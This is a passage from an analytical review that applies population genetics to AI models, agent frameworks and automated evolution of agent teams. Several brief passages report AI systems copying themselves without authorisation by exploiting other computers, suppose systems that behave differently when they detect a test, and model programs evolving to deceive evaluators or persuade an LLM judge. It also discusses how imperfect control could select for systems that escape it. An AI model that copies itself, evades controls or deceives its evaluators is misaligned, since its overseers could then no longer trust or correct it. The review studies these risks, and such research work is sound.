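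Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the labels and other metadata of pairs of models, giving rarer terms more weight. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If the changes were random copying errors, each sibling would have its own errors, and siblings would differ from each other about twice as much as from the parent. The siblings must therefore have changed in similar ways. Some of the similarity may arise because siblings can carry the same label naming their parent and get their documentation from the same software.

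Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. A child's licence differed from its parent's in 15 per cent of cases. Laufer and colleagues found that 84 per cent of those changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences, running broadly from restrictive to permissive. Models also moved from supporting many languages towards supporting only English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

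Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", but group-level drift has no preferred direction. The trends are not evidence of selection either. Suppose that a model with a restrictive licence and a model with a permissive one have ten fine-tunes each, and that the makers of four of the restrictive model's fine-tunes switch to a permissive licence. The permissive share rises from 50 to 70 per cent, although both parents had the same number of successors. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and the whole change comes from the term for imperfect inheritance.

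The study's counts also allow a rough estimate of N_e. The fine-tuning trees contain 191,072 links between parent and child, and about 119.8 million of the roughly 18.3 billion pairs of fine-tunes are siblings. Two random fine-tunes therefore have the same parent with probability 0.0066, which gives an N_e of about 152. The number of sibling trios implies that the most popular parent produced between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent of all the fine-tunes. The estimate of N_e treats several years of models as one generation and misses unrecorded parents, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

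With an effective number of 152, modest selection would soon have a larger effect than drift. If the selection differential (i) were 0.2 and heritability 0.5, the response to selection would be 1.7 times the typical displacement by drift after one generation and 2.5 times after two. This applies to traits of models, such as size or language, but not necessarily to how teams are organised, because a model can spread without bringing a particular way of organising a team with it.

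### Open frameworks and the descendants of OpenClaw

Agent frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build agents and teams, are closer to collectives. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 prominent open frameworks up to March 2026. The number of code contributors ranged from 145 for AgentScope to 5,362 for LangChain. If new frameworks copied existing ones in proportion to their number of contributors, N_e would be about 5.3.

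However, a framework's contributors are not its descendants. Zhang and colleagues list only one framework as a successor to others, Microsoft's Agent Framework, which succeeded the company's Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. They also chose frameworks that were still prominent in 2026, so their list omits many of the failures we would need to estimate selection. Popularity, as measured by GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark on the code-sharing site), is an even poorer guide. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in a single month, but it had fewer than 9 contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with LangChain's 41.

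OpenClaw has a clearer line of descent. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project that let people control their computers by messaging an AI agent. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 50 derivatives, most of them rewritten from scratch rather than built by modifying existing code. If OpenClaw is their sole parent, any two have the same parent, so N_e for that generation is 1.

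For the next generation we can use forks, the copies that GitHub users make of a project's code. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had 29,600 forks within weeks. Li and colleagues counted about 27,700 forks across its four leading derivatives by late April. OSS Insight's *The OpenClaw Forks Wave 2026* (2026) gives 8,778 for one of these derivatives, NanoClaw, which runs agents in isolated containers for security. If each fork counts as a successor, N_e among the five projects is about 3. It would be nearer 2 if OpenClaw's own forks had doubled by April. Many people fork a project and never change it, so these figures measure interest in copying better than they measure reproduction.

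The derivatives also differ mainly in features other than team organisation. Li and colleagues found that the derivatives' innovations were concentrated in security, how agents execute tasks and where the agents run.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding-agent systems and found that eight share a basic layout in which a coordinator hands out work to subordinate agents, though the details vary. Claude Code lets subagents share stored context to save money, Mistral Vibe runs them one at a time for simplicity, and Hermes by default stops them from starting subagents of their own. The study concludes that the layout emerged independently in these systems. If so, they did not inherit it from a common ancestor, and its frequency is therefore not evidence that teams with a coordinator displaced teams without one.

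The largest counts are of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted over 2 million listings in one marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier. In the collection of skills that *GitSkills* (2026) examined, 50.5 per cent of the files matched another file byte for byte. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) searched other projects for copies of skills from a public registry and found copies of only 8.5 per cent of them. Of the 3,709 pairs of skills it linked, 70.3 per cent were nearly verbatim matches.

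| Population | Census number | Rough effective number | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical teams on one platform | Thousands | 1 | One design |
| Hugging Face fine-tunes | 191,072 | 152 | Models |
| Prominent open frameworks | 15 | 5.3, if copying follows contributors | Toolkits for building agents |
| OpenClaw and four derivatives | 5 | 2 to 3, if forks count as successors | Agent software |
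| Agent skills in one marketplace | Over 2 million | Unknown | Instructions for tasks |

Skills pass from one agent to another almost unchanged, so their heritability is high. But skill marketplaces do not record which skills were derived from others, and a skill for testing code can spread among teams of every kind. Only a skill with instructions for dividing work or settling disagreements would pass on part of a team's organisation.

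### Breeders or an ecosystem?

A 2026 exchange in PNAS addressed whether open copying of this kind could lead to uncontrolled evolution. In *Evolvable AI*, published in April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

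The three authors object that Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI with domesticated animals assumes central control. Where anyone can copy and alter open models and agent templates, users, hobbyists and competitors all help determine which versions spread. This is a good reason to expect a large census number but a weaker reason to expect a large effective number (N_e), since a thousand people who all copy one popular template create a thousand successors with one parent.

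They also describe "plug-and-play" inheritance, in which a system takes a working component, such as an adapter, from another system. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic-resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. AI systems could also pass on what they learn during use, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

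Such inheritance would let a complex design evolve in fewer generations, because innovations from separate lineages could combine. But components would then spread individually rather than as part of a whole collective, as when a society borrows a single rule from a neighbour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates selection among existing variants from the inheritance of learned improvements, which does not require one lineage to displace another.

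*Evolvable AI* also argues that unless human control over reproduction is perfect, attempts at control will favour the systems best able to escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This argument depends directly on the number of independent variants. If one variant in a million can evade a particular control, a population of a million independent variants has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one that can, whereas a population of a thousand has a 0.1 per cent chance. A million identical copies are no more likely to include one than a single copy is.

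Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his PNAS commentary, that human selectors are still breeders even when there are many of them. Medieval farmers, for example, produced crop varieties through countless separate decisions, with no central programme. He adds that AI systems are less likely to all converge on one type, such as a selfish one, if their selectors have different preferences.

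The second point holds if preferences conflict. If half of all users copy the most obedient agents and the other half copy the most independent, average obedience may not change. But if nearly everyone prefers agents that are cheap and fast, thousands of breeders have the same effect as one. Wade's beetle experiments showed that human control doesn't weaken selection among collectives either. Boudry's argument is about which traits people will favour, not how strongly they can select for them.

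Boudry also argues that a desire for dominance must either be programmed or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". In *What Does AI Want?*, his later response to the three authors, he says that autonomous drives and an instinct for self-preservation take millions of rounds. He derives neither number, and the number of generations needed depends on how far the trait has to move. With i = 0.2 and h² = 0.5, selection moves the average by a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, so a shift of ten standard deviations takes 100 generations. If i were 0.01, the same shift would take 2,000.

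Wade's beetles responded within four generations, but they already ate eggs, and selection only had to change how many. The drive Boudry has in mind is new and complex, so selection would have to build it in many small steps, which could plausibly take thousands of generations. The deepest families on Hugging Face had reached about 40 generations. But if engineers or training supply a large part of the trait in one step, the number of generations no longer limits how soon it could appear.

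In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders of complex AI systems will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but notes that dog breeders also judged animals without understanding their genes.

Running copies can help reveal rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 runs, a thousand tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while 30,000 have about a 95 per cent chance. The tests must resemble real use, and they won't help if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

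The three authors also note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have done so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this did not result from evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. That is a fair claim about opportunity, but copying alone does not meet Lewontin's three conditions, and neither side in the exchange gives a minimum number of competitors. Both sides also focus mostly on the traits of individual AI systems, and a population of agents could become more deceptive without any change in how teams work.

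### From many copies to competing collectives

Rana and Singh, who joined the exchange in July, propose checking an agent system for five properties: the ability to create new instances of itself, lasting changes that instances inherit, ways of producing variation, selection pressures, and access to an outside environment. They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of descent for instructions, memories, tools and model merges, which would make it possible to calculate N_e. To detect selection among collectives, developers would also have to record how each team is organised, including who assigns work and which members can communicate.

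The population consists of competing collectives only if teams differ in organisation, their successors inherit those differences, and the differences affect how many successors they leave. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* argues that circumstances outside a group can supply the heritable differences in success that selection acts on. Teams therefore do not need to reproduce on their own initiative. A website where users copy complete team configurations could be enough.

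Suppose some team configurations on such a site let members message each other and others do not. If 90 per cent of the copies of messaging teams keep the feature and 10 per cent of the copies of other teams add it, the heritability is the difference, 0.8. If users usually copy the agents' instructions but rearrange the team themselves, the two percentages will be similar and the heritability will be near zero.

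Messaging teams might attract more copies because of their base model or their position at the top of a list. The site could test this by giving all teams the same model and computing budget and showing them in random order. If users still copied the messaging teams more often, the site could compare otherwise identical configurations with messaging on and off to see whether messaging was responsible.

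The number of generations needed would then depend on how evenly users spread their copying. With i = 0.2, a heritability of 0.8 and an effective number of 50, the response to selection would reach twice the typical displacement by drift within three generations. If users copied a few favourites so heavily that the effective number fell to 3, reaching that point would take about 42 generations, and users would have to keep inventing new forms of organisation throughout.

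## Automated search over designs for agent teams

A program can invent and test new agent teams, whereas a website where users copy team configurations relies on people to do both. The program starts with a few designs, each of which specifies the agents' roles and instructions and who sends messages to whom. A language model writes altered versions, the program scores each one on a set of tasks, and the model then alters the best to produce the next generation. Because generations don't have to wait for a product launch, a single search can go through more of them than any frontier product has so far.

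*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to search. AFlow explores a branching tree of edits to a workflow. In ADAS, a language model writes new agent programs and can draw on an archive of strong earlier ones. EvoMAS treats a team's roles, links and rules of interaction as a design that successors inherit. The survey suggests that the choice of algorithm often matters less than how the designs are written down and scored.

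### A search that breeds whole teams

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, evolve complete teams. A design gives each agent a language model, instructions and tools, and a communication graph determines whose output goes to whom. The first designs in the pool come from people, and include a debate among six agents and a pipeline in which agents draft, review and revise. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the system handles each in four steps:

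1. A language model picks several suitable designs from the pool, adapts them to the task and runs them.
2. It creates a new design by changing one component of an existing team, or by crossing two teams. A cross takes the whole communication graph from one parent and mixes the agents' instructions, models and tools from both.
3. The new team attempts the task. A language model acting as judge rates the result, and the program subtracts a penalty for tokens and time.
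4. After a set number of repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the highest-scoring design provides the answer and joins the pool.

Accuracy on 460 reasoning problems was highest with three repetitions, at 49.1 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent with one and 47.6 per cent with five. Three repetitions on each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified would produce 1,500 new designs, but the pool grew only from 3 designs to 22 before it levelled off.

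EvoMAS selects among collectives, since whole teams compete with one another and new teams inherit the organisation of earlier ones. When the system could choose a different model for each agent, its teams solved 63.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 56.4 per cent for the best single agent.

It is less clear how much the selection contributed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, the evolved teams solved 42.7 per cent using 29 million tokens. A single agent given ten attempts, with a language model choosing among them, solved 37.8 per cent using 40 million, so extra computing power alone does not explain the gain. But this comparison did not include randomly chosen team designs. A random search over teams would show whether breeding from the high scorers helped.

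In neighbouring fields, random search has been hard to beat. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compared it with an evolutionary algorithm for designing neural networks, and each did better on three of six tasks. *EvoFlux* (2026) evolves sequences of tool calls for a single agent. With one model, its best sequences scored 3.94, while the best of 18 random draws from the pool of candidates the evolutionary search had produced scored 3.91. But sequences written from scratch might have done much worse.

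### Searches that select single agents

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that selects agents individually, although the paper calls a group of agents the unit of evolution. In each round, the program ranks every agent in an archive by its own performance, with a bonus for solving an unusual set of tasks. The top two form the parent group. Each parent reads both agents' code changes and records of failure, then produces a modified version of itself. The program tests and archives each new agent separately. It forms a new pair every round, so pairs never compete with each other.

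In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which this method builds on, a coding agent from the archive rewrites its own code, and the new version joins the archive if it still works. Agents do not share experience with each other. Weng and colleagues ran their own implementation of it for 60 iterations, which produced as many agents as their method did in 30. Its best agent solved 56.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.0 per cent for theirs. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it reached 68.3 per cent after 40 iterations, compared with 88.3 per cent for their method.

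These figures measure how good an agent a program can find in a given number of attempts. They are not evidence about selection among collectives, because the program scores and copies individual agents, and no group passes on a way of working together that a rival group lacks.

### When the best score is luck

A search over real teams can still select the wrong ones. Suppose a program tests twenty designs on 50 tasks each, and every design has a true success rate of 50 per cent. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points. If F(k) is the chance that one design solves at most k tasks, the expected number solved by the best of the twenty is

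Σ [1 − F(k − 1)^20], summed over k from 1 to 50

which comes to 31.6 tasks, or 63 per cent. The winner appears to be 13 points better than average, but on 50 new tasks it would be expected to solve 25.

The table also gives a case where the designs' true success rates differ, with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of twenty such designs has a true rate of about 59 per cent, but the program may not choose it.

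| Tasks per design | Best score if all 20 are equally good | Share of score variance that is real if they differ | True rate of the winner if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 9% | 52.8% |
| 50 | 63% | 34% | 55.4% |
| 200 | 57% | 67% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 91% | 58.9% |

With ten tasks, the program's winning score is the most impressive, but the real gain is the smallest. Noise in the scores lowers the heritability of success, because successors inherit a parent's design but not the luck that raised its score.

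*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a large drop in score between selection and retesting. Its program evolves agents written as computer code, including some teams, such as three agents that debate. The program keeps five designs, adds two new ones per round for about 15 rounds, and scores each on 128 tasks. In one experiment on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, the best score rose to about 63 per cent during the search, but the winning design solved only 49.2 per cent of the test puzzles.

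If thirty designs all had a true rate of 49.2 per cent, the best would score about 58 per cent on 128 tasks. Luck could therefore explain up to two thirds of the drop. The test puzzles may also have been harder, or the search may have fitted the designs to its own puzzles. The rival methods, including ADAS and AFlow, had even larger drops.

Retesting can also show that a search produced a worse agent. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) used new episodes to compare agents found by search with the originals. One search raised the success rate from 39.4 to 46.0 per cent, and another lowered it from 27.7 to 18.7.

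### Retesting, archives and separate populations

The simplest remedy is to test promising designs again. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) searches over mixed teams of people and AI agents, and ends by re-simulating the teams it could not tell apart. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) used ADAS for comparison and, on new benchmarks, ran each candidate four times to estimate its score. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from randomness in the agents' answers. If a design always solves some tasks and always fails others, running the same 50 tasks four times is no better than running them once, whereas using 200 different tasks would halve the error.

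Without retesting, a lucky score can protect a weak design for many rounds. GRAFT keeps the score from a design's first evaluation and breaks ties in favour of the older design. Under that rule, a design with a true success rate of 50 per cent that once solved 31 of 50 tasks would outrank a new design with a true success rate of 58 per cent about three times in four.

A larger archive makes the top score more misleading, because more designs have a chance to score well by luck. If 100 designs each had a 50 per cent chance of solving any given task, the best of them would score about 68 per cent on 50 tasks. But a larger archive also preserves variation, so a good design that had bad luck stays available and may become a parent later.

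The program also has to use the archive widely. GRAFT chooses a parent by drawing three of its five designs at random and taking the highest-scoring one. If the three are always different, the top design is chosen in 60 per cent of draws, the second in 30 per cent and the third in 10 per cent. The probability that two draws give the same parent is then 0.46, which makes the effective number about 2.2.

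Separate subpopulations offer more protection. If a program divides twenty designs into four isolated groups of five, a lucky design can take over its own group but not the other three. The program can later compare the four winners on many new tasks.

Isolation also keeps good features apart. Weng and colleagues identified nine important changes to their agents' tools. The best agent from their method had eight, and the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. The other four had appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, but in branches its best agent did not descend from. Occasional exchange between groups would bring such features together, though it would also spread designs that scored well by luck.

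The strength of selection in one run can be roughly estimated from GRAFT's numbers. Thirty new designs are enough to replace a population of five designs six times. Choosing parents by draws of three gives them an average score about 0.85 standard deviations above the population's. If successors inherit half the variation in score and the effective number is 2.2, selection over the six replacements changes the average score by about 2.2 times as much as drift typically does.

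Only part of that selection pressure acts on any single feature of team organisation. If direct messages between agents accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in scores, the selection differential for messaging would be 0.19 and the ratio about 0.5. Reaching a ratio of 2 would take about 17 independent runs, analysed together.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

In the searches so far, people chose the starting designs and wrote the search procedure. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models what would happen if AI systems kept designing their own successors. In an endless tree, each program branches into the programs it might design next, and its code determines the probability of each branch. People control only fitness, meaning the computing resources that each program's descendants receive.

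Immediate fitness is a poor guide to long-run success in this model, because a program may design weak successors. Let Z(s) be the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. It equals the product of the lineage's average fitness in each of those generations. The lineage exponent is the long-run growth factor per generation:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing, so its exponent is 1. B's exponent is 1.5, and its lineage is larger from the third generation on. After ten generations, B's descendants make up 95 per cent of the two lineages combined.

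Average fitness need not rise, since every program might design a successor worse than itself. Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking. Each program must, with probability at least η, produce a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only produce copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach.

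To see why, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 0.1. Locked lines with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation. An unlocked program with a fitness of 2 sends at least a tenth of its successors into such a line, so it adds at most 1.8 successors to the rest of the population. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less add at most 1.9. So the rest grows more slowly than the best locked lines, and its share shrinks towards zero. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

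The proof treats the population as infinitely divisible. If a tenth of a program's successors are locked copies, exactly a tenth of its output goes to them, and even a one-in-a-billion share grows at its expected rate. The model has no group-level drift because it does not include random sampling of a finite population.

With only a handful of lineages, the guarantee would fail. A program that leaves two successors, each with a 10 per cent chance of being a locked copy, has an 81 per cent chance of leaving none. Even a lineage that keeps its advantage can disappear. In Harris's model, a lineage that starts with a fifth of the population and grows 10 per cent faster than the rest is certain to exceed 95 per cent within 46 generations. In the Moran process with five competitors, the same advantage leads to takeover only 24 per cent of the time. Programs never recur in Harris's tree, so the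 population could make up the loss only if another branch produced an equally good program.

Harris also shows that if fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently, η-locking with bounded fitness drives both to their maximum. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, though programs may still learn to exploit those. EvoMAS could face a similar problem because a language model judges its teams, so a team might win by being persuasive. The judge did little harm in EvoMAS's short searches, where replacing the judge's ratings with the correct answers improved accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.4 points.

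The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any merging of their code. But EvoMAS and GRAFT both combine existing designs to make new ones, so their lines of descent form a network that a tree can only approximate.

### Engineering or selection?

Automated search over team designs is a form of artificial selection, which is still selection, as Wade's beetle experiments showed. This answers the objection that the search is just engineering. People don't usually say that a developer who tests twenty prototypes and keeps the best is watching natural selection, and a language model that reads a record of failures and repairs the fault is nothing like random mutation, but neither point rules out artificial selection.

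The reply is right about the word, but it doesn't establish how much of the change selection explains. The language model could edit every team in the same direction without selection, just as firms can all cut their own costs. Some EvoMAS teams had about 70 per cent fewer agents than earlier designs. Selection may have favoured small teams, because the score includes a penalty for cost, or the language model may have tended to simplify. Running the same edits on randomly chosen parents, as in Wade's control, would separate the two explanations.

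One of GRAFT's experiments shows how much the edits can matter. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the selection rules fixed and changed only whether they gave the language model examples of each parent's successes and failures. On mathematics problems in several languages, the examples raised accuracy from 56.7 to 91.6 per cent, partly because they showed that answers were in the wrong format. On ARC the gain was only 1.3 points.

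The edits can also make separate searches look alike. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* repeated three of its searches twice each, without shared memory. The lists of edits overlapped by more than 75 per cent, although the searches found them in different orders. The overlap was 18 of 20 edits for the method and agent whose success rate had fallen by 9 points. This similarity may only reflect one language model's tendencies, rather than the low contingency and perhaps strong selection that matching reruns would normally suggest.

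### Evidence from family trees

Complete records of descent could provide another test. *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that other researchers had applied to coronavirus genomes. The method is used to find mutations that help a virus multiply inside its host but hinder its spread to new hosts. Such a mutation should appear in the family tree more often than chance predicts, but the branches that carry it should be smaller or die out sooner. The method ranks each branch by size and duration against branches that started with other mutations, then tests whether the average rank differs from the midpoint.

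In simulated epidemics among 200,000 to 1.2 million people, the method detected mutations that changed fitness by 30 per cent but missed those that changed it by 10 per cent.

The equivalent in a search over teams would be an edit that improves an agent's own score but leaves its team with fewer successors. EvoMAS would suit a study of such edits in one respect, because each cross takes its communication graph from a single parent. Each graph therefore has a single line of descent, even though the agents' instructions have mixed ancestry.

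A typical GRAFT run produces only about 30 new designs in total, and Moreno and colleagues caution that their statistical test is unreliable with around 30 observations or fewer. An edit may also appear often because the language model tends to suggest it. Since the method tests for conflict between levels, it would miss selection among teams whose members do not compete with one another. For those teams, it would be simpler to record how many successors each design leaves, and to compare designs with and without a feature in both runs with selection and runs with random parents.
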